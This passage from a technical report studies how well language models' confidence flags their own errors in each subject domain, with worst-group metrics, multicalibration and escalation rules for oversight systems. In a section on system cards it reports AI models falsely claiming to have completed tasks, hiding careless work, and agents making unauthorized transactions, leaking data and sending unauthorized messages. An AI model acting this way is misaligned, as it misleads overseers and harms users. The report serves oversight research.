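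The low score for degenerative joint disease matters less. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that it has much clinical importance, and some of the apparent weakness may come from the original labels, which marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal. A breakdown can therefore reveal both dangerous and trivial failures, and someone has to judge which are which.

### Fixed lists, uses and error audits

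Evaluators can choose domains by writing a full list before testing, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call schema completion. Experts can agree on the list, and results can be compared across models. A developer also can't redraw the boundaries after seeing the scores. But the list protects only against failures that its writers thought of, and new treatments or diseases can make it out of date.

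A sensible list of domains can also group subjects that don't behave alike. Cacioli tested this in the Atlas by calculating an AUROC for each model in each MMLU subject and correlating pairs of subjects across the models. If natural science were a coherent domain, a model with a low AUROC in one science subject would tend to have low AUROCs in the others. But the average correlation was 0.173 whether or not the two subjects shared a domain. A model's self-monitoring could therefore fail in one subject in each of several domains and barely affect any domain's score.

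However, this is weak evidence that the six domains have nothing in common. The Atlas has about 27 questions per subject, and most models got only a few of them wrong, so each subject's AUROC is very noisy. This noise pulls both correlations towards zero and makes a real difference between them hard to detect. Pooling errors across models doesn't provide clear support for the domains either. Among the 47 subjects with at least 30 pooled errors, applied subjects had an average rank of 19.6, science subjects 21.1 and formal subjects 28.8, and the applied subjects' lead over the other two groups combined was not significant (p = 0.18). The domains are useful for describing average performance, but a model's score in one of them is a poor guide to any particular subject.

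Another option is to group tasks by use or by the harm an error could cause. A hospital might separate drug doses from appointment letters, although a subject list would put both under medicine. This grouping helps the hospital make decisions, such as which answers a doctor must check. But each organisation will group tasks differently, which makes results harder to compare.

Results should also be broken down by type of task. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared the calibration error of stated confidence with that of token probabilities in five small models. On MMLU-Pro, stated confidence had the higher calibration error in every model, by 0.29 to 0.58. On four easier tests, the difference was usually near zero or in favour of stated confidence. They found the strongest failures where the models were often wrong and their token probabilities were spread over several answers, a pattern that could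 easily be missed if results are broken down only by subject.

Developers can also look for domains by examining a model's errors. A radiologist found the problem with chest drains this way, after noticing that many of the collapsed lungs the model had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether it had a drain, and the researchers measured the model's performance on each group. This method depends on what the reviewer happens to notice, so it can easily miss a rare but dangerous subset.

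### Searching for failing subsets automatically

Automatic methods look for groups of similar cases with unusually high error rates. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into $k$ clusters. It assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the clusters settle. Their procedure has five steps:

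1. Take all test cases of one class, such as collapsed lungs, and record the model's internal features for each case just before its final output.
2. Run k-means on these features four times, with $k$ set to 2, 3, 4 and 5.
3. For each $k$, consider only clusters with more than 100 cases, and pick the two whose error rates differ most.
4. Of the four resulting pairs, keep the one whose centres are furthest apart.
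5. Have a person examine the two clusters to find out what distinguishes them.

Clustering worked well on the collapsed lung cases, where chest drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster. On the bone and joint X-rays, it failed to separate the subsets the researchers already knew about. Metal hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, and degenerative disease in 12% and 8%.

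Clustering can find only differences that the model's features preserve. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a machine took the image. If that variation causes the errors, the clusters may not reveal it. Breaking results down by recorded attributes can also fail, because hospital records may not contain the relevant attribute. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter clinically don't always match the information developers have.

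A developer could use the same procedure, with two changes, to find pockets where a language model's self-monitoring fails. First, the clusters would need more than 100 questions if the model is accurate. At 92% accuracy, the model would get only about eight of 100 questions wrong, too few for a reliable AUROC. Second, the developer would need to find the clusters with one set of questions and score them on another, so that luck doesn't inflate the difference.

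A fixed list is better than an automatic search for a published score because other people can repeat it, while a search is better for finding candidates to add to the next version of the list.

### Several summaries of the same six scores

Once the domains are fixed, a developer still has to decide how to summarise them. The table shows several summaries for two models from the Atlas with almost the same pooled AUROC:

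| Summary | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled AUROC | 0.712 | 0.708 |
| Mean weighted by questions | 0.655 | 0.712 |
| Mean weighted by errors | 0.706 | 0.723 |
| Mean with equal weights | 0.657 | 0.712 |
| Mean of the worst two domains | 0.529 | 0.626 |
| Minimum | 0.485 (natural science) | 0.615 (factual recall) |
| Lowest end of any domain's 95% interval | 0.449 (humanities) | 0.444 (factual recall) |
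| Harm-weighted mean, applied subjects count five times | 0.750 | 0.762 |
| Harm-weighted mean, natural science counts five times | 0.588 | 0.682 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is slightly ahead on pooled AUROC but clearly behind on the equal-weight mean and the minimum. Its equal-weight mean is 0.055 below its pooled AUROC, and most of that gap comes from weighting the domains equally. It made 17 of its 62 errors in applied subjects, its best domain, and six each in humanities and formal reasoning. Weighting the domains by their number of errors gives a mean of 0.706, close to the pooled AUROC.

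A mean weighted by question count depends on which counts are used. Cacioli drew the same number of questions from each domain, but MMLU has 3,610 questions available in applied subjects and 987 in the humanities. Weighting by the available questions would raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean from 0.655 to 0.696. Neither set of weights reflects what real users ask, so a developer who wants to predict performance in a product should weight each domain by how often the product's users ask about it.

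The mean of the worst two domain scores is less sensitive to a single unlucky score than the minimum is. It can still hide one severe failure if the model scores well in the second-worst domain.

Ranking domains by the lower end of their intervals prevents a developer from passing by testing too little, but the ranking depends heavily on how the intervals are calculated. By the published intervals, Gemini 2.5 Pro's worst domain is the humanities, with a lower end of 0.449, even though its AUROC there is 0.623. Natural science looks better, at 0.469, only because its bootstrap interval is too narrow. Hanley and McNeil's formula would put its lower end at about 0.26, the lowest of the six domains.

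The harm-weighted means use invented weights. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the means range from 0.588 to 0.750 depending on which domain counts most, so a harm-weighted score is hard to interpret without its weights. Weighting the errors that escape review is also more natural than weighting AUROCs, because the harms from errors add up. In the earlier example with one threshold, 18 errors escaped review in domain A and 36 in domain B. If an error in B does ten times as much harm as one in A, B accounts for 360 of the 378 units of harm, or 95%.

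### Comparing a domain with the rest

If every domain shares one threshold, it matters whether confidence in one domain is on the same scale as elsewhere. A developer can't check this with the domain's own AUROC (subgroup AUROC), but can with two cross-group AUROCs. One compares right answers in the domain with wrong answers elsewhere, and the other compares right answers elsewhere with wrong answers in the domain.

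The table gives these three values for a domain in four different states. It assumes that confidence follows bell curves of equal width and that the AUROC in the rest of the test is 0.80:

| Confidence in the domain | Subgroup AUROC | Right here, wrong elsewhere | Right elsewhere, wrong here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as elsewhere | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One standard deviation lower | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
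| No signal, centred between right and wrong answers elsewhere | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Right and wrong answers swapped | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the second row, confidence works well for separating right answers from wrong ones within the domain, but the domain's right answers get about the same confidence as wrong answers elsewhere. A shared threshold would escalate too many of these right answers, as it did in several of the language tests. If the domain's confidence were one standard deviation higher instead, the two cross-group values would swap and the threshold would let too many errors through.

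Cross-group values can be easier to estimate in a small domain. Gemini 2.5 Pro made only seven errors in natural science but 55 in other subjects, so a comparison between its right science answers and its errors in other subjects would be fairly precise. This would show whether its confidence in right science answers was unusually low, but it wouldn't measure its confidence in science errors.

### Can a worst-group metric be trusted?

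A worst-group metric reveals failures that averages hide. It also gives developers a reason to fix the weakest domain, whereas an average can rise when a strong domain improves, even if the weakest does not. But the worst-group score is easy to distort.

Merging domains can raise the worst-group score without changing the model. In the earlier example, the threshold caught 80% of the errors in domain A and 10% of those in domain B, so the worst-group score is 10%. If the developer merges the two domains, the score becomes 58%. A developer who splits the test into many small domains is likely to get a lower score than one who uses a few broad ones, even if their models are equally good.

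The minimum is also sensitive to noise. The humanities are the weakest domain for three of the eight Claude models in the Atlas:

| Model | Errors in the humanities | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 0.678 | 0.409 to 0.919 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 0.704 | 0.421 to 0.940 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0.692 | 0.389 to 0.970 |

Each interval is consistent with both no signal and an excellent one. The agreement among the three models isn't strong evidence of a real weakness, because they are closely related and answered the same questions. Trying to improve the minimum could therefore mean targeting seven or eight unusual questions.

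A worst-group metric can also let an unimportant domain decide the result. Suppose one model has an AUROC of 0.85 on medical questions and 0.55 on crossword clues, and another has 0.65 on both. The second model has the higher minimum, but a hospital should prefer the first.

A developer should fix and publish the domains before testing, so that no one can hide a failure by merging domains afterward. Each domain should have its own standard, based on how much harm an error there would do. The crossword clues could then have a low standard or none. Developers would assess whether the model's self-monitoring is good enough for each domain's purpose, instead of which domain is worst.

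Because domain scores are noisy, a report should give an interval for each score and set a minimum number of errors per domain. Domains below that minimum should be listed as "not established" rather than left out. If a developer dropped Gemini 2.5 Pro's domains with fewer than ten errors, natural science, formal reasoning and the humanities would disappear, and its lowest domain score would rise from 0.485 to 0.619. A more accurate model would have more domains dropped, because it makes fewer errors. Listing these domains as not established keeps developers from benefiting from missing evidence and shows them where to test more. At the error rate in Gemini 2.5 Pro's science results, reaching 20 errors would take about 490 questions.

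### What developers report

Two system cards from September 2026 suggest that developers break down a model's conduct in more detail than its knowledge of its own errors. A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, includes AA-Omniscience, a factual test covering 41 topics in which the model can answer or abstain. The card gives Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. It also breaks the results down into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but not by topic.

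The net score could hide a complete failure in one topic. If the 41 topics had equal numbers of questions, a model could get every answer wrong in one topic, average 0.61 in the other 40, and still have a net score of 0.57. Models that abstain at very different rates can also have the same net score. A model that gets 60% right and 3% wrong and abstains on the rest has a net score of 0.57, as does one that never abstains and gets 78.5% right. The split into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions distinguishes these two models, but only a split by topic could reveal the failure in a single topic.

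The test's publisher, Artificial Analysis, assesses knowledge in separate domains, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article also shows that a combined score can hide a weak result on one component. The earlier Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the overall AA-Omniscience index but 15th on the component that measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. Its first place in factual recall raised its overall rank.

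Anthropic reports honesty in more detail. Its automated audit has eight separate measures of misleading behaviour, including false claims to have completed a task and failure to disclose careless work, all with 95% intervals. Mythos 5.1 made fewer false completion claims than earlier models. But on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, it was less honest than the Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview, so a single honesty score would have combined an improvement with a decline. Anthropic attributes the decline to a greater willingness to follow instructions to assert things such as that the moon landing was faked.

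OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports hallucinations as two rates on conversations where users had flagged a factual error: how often the model makes any error, and how often it repeats the flagged one. It doesn't divide these rates by subject. For unintended actions by agents in simulated workplaces, however, it gives results by type of harm. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a policy that tells the model when to ask the user for approval. The table shows the overall rates and four of the seven types:

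| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized messages | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The policy greatly reduced unauthorized transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving data leaks as its most common failure. For GPT-6 Astra, the overall rate fell slightly, while data leaks and service disruption rose slightly. OpenAI gives no counts or intervals with these figures, so a reader can't tell whether the small increases are real. The figures measure misconduct rather than self-monitoring, but a similar table could show how often a model admits each type of violation.

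Some findings about individual domains appear only in words. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November system card on an exercise in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 for biological research. The card describes the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overestimated how original small variations on existing work were. This warning is useful to biologists, but without a score, no one can compare the model's calibration here with its calibration in other domains or check whether the next model is better.

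### Rules on reporting by group

Existing rules cover reporting by groups of people more than by groups of tasks. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk AI system to state its level of accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for the specific people or groups on whom it is meant to be used. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to give the expected overall accuracy and the accuracy for such groups. Neither provision mentions a breakdown by subject or a measure of how well a model judges its own answers.

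The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in 2023 by the US standards agency NIST, advises developers to pair accuracy measurements with realistic test sets and details of the method. It says the measurements may include separate results for different segments of the data, which could include subjects and languages, but it leaves the choice to the developer.

### A model reporting table

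A table of results by domain needs to include the exact prompt and the formula used to normalise token probabilities, because both can affect the results. When Karmakar and Chatterjee placed the instruction before a single-sentence input instead of next to the question, accuracy fell by 6 to 47 percentage points in all ten combinations of model and test. Using a different normalisation formula changed the calibration error by an average of 0.149.

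A report should also give the share of readable confidence values for each domain and prompt. It should state when the developer chose the domains, how they graded the answers, and which method produced the intervals.

The table below applies these ideas to GPT-5.4's results in the Atlas, using an illustrative standard of 0.70 for every domain. The result is "met" if the whole 95% interval lies above 0.70 and "not met" if the whole interval lies below it. It is "not established" if the interval includes 0.70 or if there are fewer than ten errors. The overall interval comes from Hanley and McNeil's formula, and the others are Cacioli's.

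| Domain | Usable answers | Accuracy | Errors | AUROC | 95% interval | Standard of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 250 of 250 | 88.4% | 29 | 0.818 | 0.735 to 0.887 | Met |
| Factual recall | 250 of 250 | 91.6% | 21 | 0.777 | 0.652 to 0.880 | Not established |
| Social and moral | 250 of 250 | 89.2% | 27 | 0.747 | 0.638 to 0.849 | Not established |
| Natural science | 250 of 250 | 88.8% | 28 | 0.649 | 0.533 to 0.754 | Not established |
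| Humanities and comprehension | 250 of 250 | 95.6% | 11 | 0.640 | 0.397 to 0.876 | Not established |
| Formal reasoning | 250 of 250 | 83.6% | 41 | 0.539 | 0.452 to 0.631 | Not met |
| All questions | 1,500 of 1,500 | 89.5% | 157 | 0.649 | 0.61 to 0.69 | Not met |

The applied domain passes the standard even though the overall score fails it, so a breakdown can also identify a domain where confidence is more useful than the average suggests. Both firm domain results would hold if the intervals were widened to account for testing six domains. The other four domains need more questions to give firm results. A developer with access to the individual answers should also report each domain's calibration error and the share of its wrong answers that pass the intended confidence threshold.

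## Can confidence be corrected domain by domain?

If a model states 80% confidence in its law answers but gets only 65% of them right, a developer can subtract 15 points from its stated confidence in law without changing the model. This correction is harder when domains overlap, and it changes only the level of confidence.

### Multicalibration

Correcting confidence separately in each domain is simple unless domains overlap. A medical question in Swahili, for example, belongs to two domains that may need different corrections. Multicalibration is calibration within every group in a chosen collection, even if the groups overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to protect people from predictions that are accurate on average but wrong for a subgroup.

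Take the answers in group $g$ that have confidence $p$, and let $\Delta(p,g)$ be the share of them that are right, minus $p$. Confidence is perfectly multicalibrated if $\Delta(p,g)=0$ for every group and every level. In practice, developers allow a small tolerance $\alpha$. In the version that Detommaso and colleagues use, the requirement for every group is

$$P(g)\sum_p P(p \mid g)\,\Delta(p,g)^2 < \alpha,$$

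where $P(g)$ is the group's share of all answers and $P(p \mid g)$ is the share of the group's answers that have confidence $p$.

The factor $P(g)$ makes the guarantee weak for small groups. With a tolerance of 0.001, confidence can be off by 0.05 in a group with 40% of the answers, but by 0.32 in a group with 1%. A developer worried about a small domain therefore needs a stricter tolerance or a separate check of that domain.

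The basic algorithm has four steps:

1. Round each confidence to a fixed grid, such as multiples of 0.05.
2. For every group and confidence level, calculate $\Delta^2$ and multiply it by the share of all answers that are in that group at that level.
3. Where this product is largest, shift the confidence by $\Delta$.
4. Repeat until every group meets the tolerance.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, always with 80% confidence, and gets 800 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated overall. The developer chooses two groups, medicine and Swahili, and a tolerance of 0.001:

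| Questions | Number | Share right | Confidence at the start | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, English | 300 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Medicine, Swahili | 100 | 40% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Other subjects, Swahili | 100 | 70% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Other subjects, English | 500 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In medicine, 280 of 400 answers are right, so $\Delta$ is −0.10 and the product is 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. In Swahili, 110 of 200 are right, so $\Delta$ is −0.25 and the product is 0.2 × 0.0625 = 0.0125. Swahili has the larger product, so the algorithm starts there and lowers all 200 confidences to 0.55.

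After this round, the model's confidence on medical questions in Swahili is 0.55, but it gets only 40% of them right. Round 2 lowers its confidence on these questions to 0.40. Its confidence on the other Swahili questions is then too low, so round 3 raises it to 0.70. Correcting each group only once would not have worked, because the right confidence is 0.70 for medicine as a whole and 0.55 for Swahili as a whole, but 0.40 for questions in both.

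Each shift lowers the Brier score by exactly the product from step 2, so round 1 takes it from 0.16 to 0.1475. Since the score can't fall below zero, the process must end. Confidence on the 500 English questions about other subjects stays too low because they belong to neither group. Adding a group that contains all the answers would let the algorithm raise that confidence.

### Results on short answers

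Detommaso and colleagues were the first to apply multicalibration to language models' confidence. Earlier uses relied on data with columns such as age or sex. Prompts don't have these, so Detommaso and colleagues grouped questions by clustering numerical representations of their meaning and, separately, by asking a language model which categories each question belonged to. They tested four open models on six sets of questions, using 80% of each set to fit the correction and 20% to test it. The confidence they corrected was P(True), the probability the model gives to its answer being correct.

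The basic algorithm overfitted by adjusting to chance patterns in small groups. On MMLU it lowered the Brier score from 0.305 to 0.252, but ordinary calibration, which ignores groups, reached 0.228. The researchers changed the algorithm to correct all answers above or below a given confidence level, which gave it larger samples than a single confidence level would. The revised algorithm also rescaled confidence instead of shifting it by a constant, and stopped when the Brier score no longer improved on separate data or when the next set to correct was too small. With these changes, multicalibration reached 0.225.

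The results by subject are similar. Averaged over 16 MMLU topics, the squared calibration error was 0.091 initially, 0.027 after ordinary rescaling and 0.023 after the improved multicalibration. These correspond to typical gaps between confidence and accuracy of about 0.30, 0.16 and 0.15. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting overconfidence that the topics shared. In religion, the improved method did worse than ordinary calibration by bins, with an error of 0.064 compared with 0.033.

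### Results on biographies

Groups mattered much more in Liu and Wu's *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024). Liu and Wu had two open 7-billion-parameter models write biographies of 8,541 people, and used a language model to split the texts into separate claims and check them. They defined 77 overlapping groups using single facts about each person and pairs of those facts.

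Confidence in each of Llama 2's claims was based on how often the claim reappeared in other versions of the biography. Ordinary calibration lowered the squared error over all claims from 0.323 to 0.00022, but the error in the worst group was still 0.058, about 263 times as high. These errors correspond to a gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.015 overall and 0.24 in the worst group.

Liu and Wu's best method was a single logistic regression that predicts whether a claim is right from its original confidence and its group memberships. It cut the worst group's error to 0.006 and slightly improved the overall result. The regression is simpler than the iterative algorithm, but it guarantees only that confidence matches accuracy on average in each group, not at every confidence level.

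A similar problem appeared with conformal prediction, which removes doubtful claims until all the remaining ones are right with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The methods hit their target almost exactly over all biographies, but within groups they missed it by up to 0.1 on average. Using group information helped, though less than it did for calibration.

### Groups based on written reasoning

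Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out within a topic. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B's answers on computer security. After a correction by topic, answers with a confidence of 70% to 80% looked well calibrated, with a mean confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was 50.0% when the model's reasoning included more than one serious candidate answer, and 90.6% for the rest.

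The researchers therefore added groups based on how the model reasoned. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, read only the reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, admitted to guessing or corrected an earlier claim. The table gives the Brier scores on answers that played no part in fitting the correction:

| Groups used for the correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
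|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| All answers as one group | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Grouping answers by reasoning as well as topic lowered the score by 4.5% to 15.0%. Simpler groups, based on the length of the reasoning and on words such as "perhaps" and "however", also helped on all four tests, but by less. Calibration in the worst topic didn't clearly improve or decline, so the gain came mainly from telling answers apart within topics.

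The method requires only that some visible feature of the reasoning correlates with errors, so the reasoning need not be an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. The method also doesn't reward or penalise the model for what it writes, which avoids the problem Google had when a penalty affected Gemini's reasoning.

However, adding groups doesn't always help. Fedorova and colleagues construct a small example in which an extra group worsens the final Brier score, because an early shift gives the same confidence to answers with very different chances of being right.

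### Missing information

Suppose a model always states a confidence of 0.9 in domain A, where it gets 90% of answers right, and 0.5 in domain B, where it gets 50% right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated in both domains, so multicalibration would leave it unchanged. Yet because every answer in a domain gets the same confidence, the AUROC within each domain is 0.5, and the scores can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones there.

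Confidence set at the right level for each domain is still useful. If an error costs five times as much as a review, the agent should act on every answer in A and escalate every answer in B. If the model stated 0.9 in B as well, the agent would act on those answers too, at an average cost of 2.5 reviews per question instead of one. But escalating every answer in B spends half of the reviewer's time on answers that are right. If the model's confidence identified the errors, the agent could escalate only those, which would halve the cost to 0.5 reviews per question.

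Correcting confidence within a domain can lower the Brier score only by reducing miscalibration. Domains A and B have no miscalibration, so their scores stay at 0.09 and 0.25. Any correction that keeps a domain's answers in the same order of confidence also leaves its AUROC unchanged.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a lender that gives every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. These predictions are perfectly calibrated for the community, but they hurt the members who are likely to repay. Identifying those members requires more data, so multicalibration can't help them much if the lender knows only who belongs to the community.

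A correction can improve discrimination within a domain if it divides the domain's answers into groups and the grouping adds new information. The computer security figures imply that 34 of the 87 answers came from reasoning that considered several possibilities. If all 87 had the same confidence, the AUROC among them would be 0.5. Changing the confidence to 0.50 for the 34 and 0.91 for the other 53 would raise the AUROC to 0.76, because the reasoning contained information that the original confidence lacked. The 0.76 is a little optimistic because it uses the same answers to set the new values and to test them.

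### Reversing an inverted signal

In the earlier law example of an inverted signal, the model was right on 60 of the 100 answers it gave at 90% confidence and on 90 of the 100 it gave at 60% confidence. Swapping the two confidence values makes confidence perfectly calibrated in law and raises the AUROC from 0.30 to 0.70.

The basic multicalibration algorithm would not find this swap. It would first move one set of answers, for example from 0.9 to 0.6, where they would mix with the 100 answers already there. Because 75% of the combined 200 are right, it would then move them all to 0.75. The result is calibrated, but merging the two sets reduces the AUROC to 0.5. Methods that force the corrected confidence to rise with the original one would also produce a flat 0.75. To keep the two sets distinct, the developer has to correct both levels at once, starting from the original confidences.

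The swap also needs enough labelled answers. In the law example, accuracy differs by 30 points between the two levels, which is more than five standard errors. With 10 answers at each level instead of 100, the same difference would be only about 1.7 standard errors. Many apparent inversions in the Atlas's noisy profiles of individual models would probably fail this test.

A mistaken reversal does more damage than a mistaken shift. If a new version of the model is right on 90% of the answers where it states 90% and on 60% of those where it states 60%, keeping the old swap gives the less accurate answers the higher confidence. When the evidence is unclear, it is safer to use the domain's accuracy as the confidence for every answer in it, and to escalate them all if that figure is below the threshold.

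### Labels, unnamed groups and changes over time

Correcting confidence in each group requires answers that someone has marked right or wrong. A developer needs about 250 marked answers to estimate an accuracy of about 80% to within 5 points. Doing that at five confidence levels in each of the 57 MMLU subjects would take about 70,000. Methods that share information between groups, such as Liu and Wu's regression, need fewer. Fedorova and colleagues suggest that a stronger language model could mark the answers, if used with caution, but its mistakes would carry over into the correction.

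Covering more groups takes fewer additional labelled cases than covering smaller ones. In the bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove, the number of labelled cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. But halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the number of cases by 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45.

The guarantee covers only the groups in the collection. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) looked for other groups automatically. They asked open models for people's birth dates, the founders of companies and the composers of songs. They then used a decision tree to divide the questions into eight groups, using the model's internal representation of each question to separate those where it was overconfident from those where it was underconfident. They corrected the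 model's confidence separately for each group.

For LLaMA-7B on composers, ordinary calibration improved the Brier score from 0.587 to 0.339 but nearly doubled the grouping loss, from 0.047 to 0.088. Grouping loss is the part of the Brier score due to differences among answers with the same confidence. Correcting the eight groups lowered the grouping loss to 0.009 and the Brier score to 0.271. The method had no advantage on open-ended questions. The groups are also unnamed, so someone still has to examine them to find out which kinds of question the model misjudges.

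*MCGrad* (2025) notes that the original method's running time grows at least in proportion to the number of groups, and that existing methods lack safeguards against making a model worse. The paper's own method improved the ECE of 86% of more than 120 models on an internal platform. The ECE of the other 14% did not improve, which is a reason to test any correction on fresh data before using it.

A correction can also do harm when the questions change. Fedorova and colleagues fitted corrections on one test and applied them to another. A correction by topic and reasoning fitted on PopQA worsened the Brier score on MMLU from 0.233 to 0.269, and a correction by topic alone worsened it to 0.432. The model got 21% of the PopQA questions right and 83% of the MMLU questions, so the correction probably lowered its confidence far too much. In the other 11 pairings, correction by topic and reasoning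 beat no correction. Reasoning groups transferred better than topics, perhaps because hesitation accompanies errors in many subjects.

A model update can cause the same problem even if the questions stay the same. If a new version already states 65% confidence in law and is right 65% of the time, subtracting the old 15 points makes it underconfident. Confidence did drop between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5. A developer should check the correction against newly labelled answers after each update, or use an online method that adjusts as new labels arrive.

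### A separate predictor

A developer can instead train a separate program to predict whether a model's answer is right. The program can use information that the model's stated confidence leaves out, such as its internal activations, its reasoning or the answers of other models. On MathBench, for example, the average judgment of many models was a better guide to whether GPT-4o's answers were right than GPT-4o's own judgment.

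Zhou and colleagues applied this principle to languages. For each language, their method chooses which of a model's layers to read confidence from, instead of adjusting the confidence from the last layer. This can recover a signal that the last layers weaken, which no adjustment of the final confidence could do.

A separate predictor also needs labels, and it can fail in the same ways as confidence. It may learn only which questions are hard, like the probe that Bulut reconstructed. Its scores may also be badly calibrated in some domains. Fedorova and colleagues give this as a reason for using the reasoning to form groups, because a new scoring program that read the reasoning would still need a correction by topic.

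### Training the model to state better confidence

Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, can change which answers a model is more confident in, as well as how confident it is overall. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B the same questions several times and measured how often each model repeated its most common answer. They converted that share into a probability of being right, based on accuracy at each level of agreement, and trained the models to state that probability. After training, a model can give its confidence in a single response.

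The table gives the results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on three datasets together:

| Test | Used in training | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | Yes | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Yes | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Yes | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | No | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
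| MetaMedQA (medicine) | No | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law) | No | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

On the first two tests, the model's confidence went from being almost no signal of correctness to a useful one. Its accuracy hardly changed, so the gain came from better self-assessment. The Brier reward achieved less for Qwen3-8B, improving its calibration but not its discrimination. A likely reason is that agreement among samples gave the model something informative to learn.

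The benefits carried over only partly to untrained domains. AUROC rose by 0.04 to 0.06, compared with 0.11 to 0.24 in the trained ones, and the gain in law was not significant. Calibration got worse on TruthfulQA, whose questions involve common misconceptions. A model that consistently repeats a misconception will look reliable by this measure.

Steyvers and colleagues found that broader training helped. When they also trained GPT-4.1-mini to say which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, AUROC reached 0.76 on TruthfulQA, 0.79 in medicine and 0.66 in law, all significantly higher than before training. Training only on the comparisons didn't improve the stated confidence. Training on a single dataset was also less reliable. In the comparison task, it brought little or no improvement on the other datasets and sometimes made results worse.

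Fine-tuning and correction can therefore work together. In law, the fine-tuned model's confidence gave some indication of which answers were right, but it was still off by 0.20 on average, or 0.15 with the broader training. A few hundred labelled legal answers could correct most of that error in the overall level of confidence. With an AUROC of 0.66, many wrong answers would still get higher confidence than right ones, and improving that ranking would take further training or another source of information.

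## How should an oversight system use self-reports of uneven quality?

An oversight system should use a model's self-reports to decide what to leave unchecked only in domains where tests have shown that the reports identify errors. In other domains, it needs evidence from outside the model. This takes more work than using one threshold for everything, mainly because someone has to measure how well the reports identify errors in each domain and keep those measurements up to date.

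### A rule for each state of the signal

| State of the signal in a domain | Rule |
|---|---|
| Informative | Act on an answer when its confidence passes a threshold set for that domain |
| Informative, wrong level | Correct the level first, then apply the threshold |
| Absent | Ignore confidence, and use the model's accuracy in the domain to decide whether to check all its answers |
| Inverted | Treat as absent until new labelled answers confirm the inversion |
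| Untested | Check answers from outside until there are enough results to choose another rule |

If an error costs five times as much as a review, the system should act on an answer without review only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. A developer should set the confidence threshold by the accuracy of the answers just above it, because the average over all accepted answers can exceed 80% even when those answers fall short. Suppose a domain has equal numbers of answers in two confidence bands. Answers at 90 or above are right 95% of the time, and those between 80 and 90 are right 75% of the time. With a threshold of 80, accepted answers are right 85% of the time on average. But acting on an answer in the lower band costs, on average, 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 times as much as reviewing it, so the threshold should be 90.

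When a model's self-reports carry no signal in a domain, an oversight system can ignore them and still act on every answer without escalating, if the model is accurate enough there. In an untested domain, the developer may not know the model's accuracy either, so checking the answers is the safer default.

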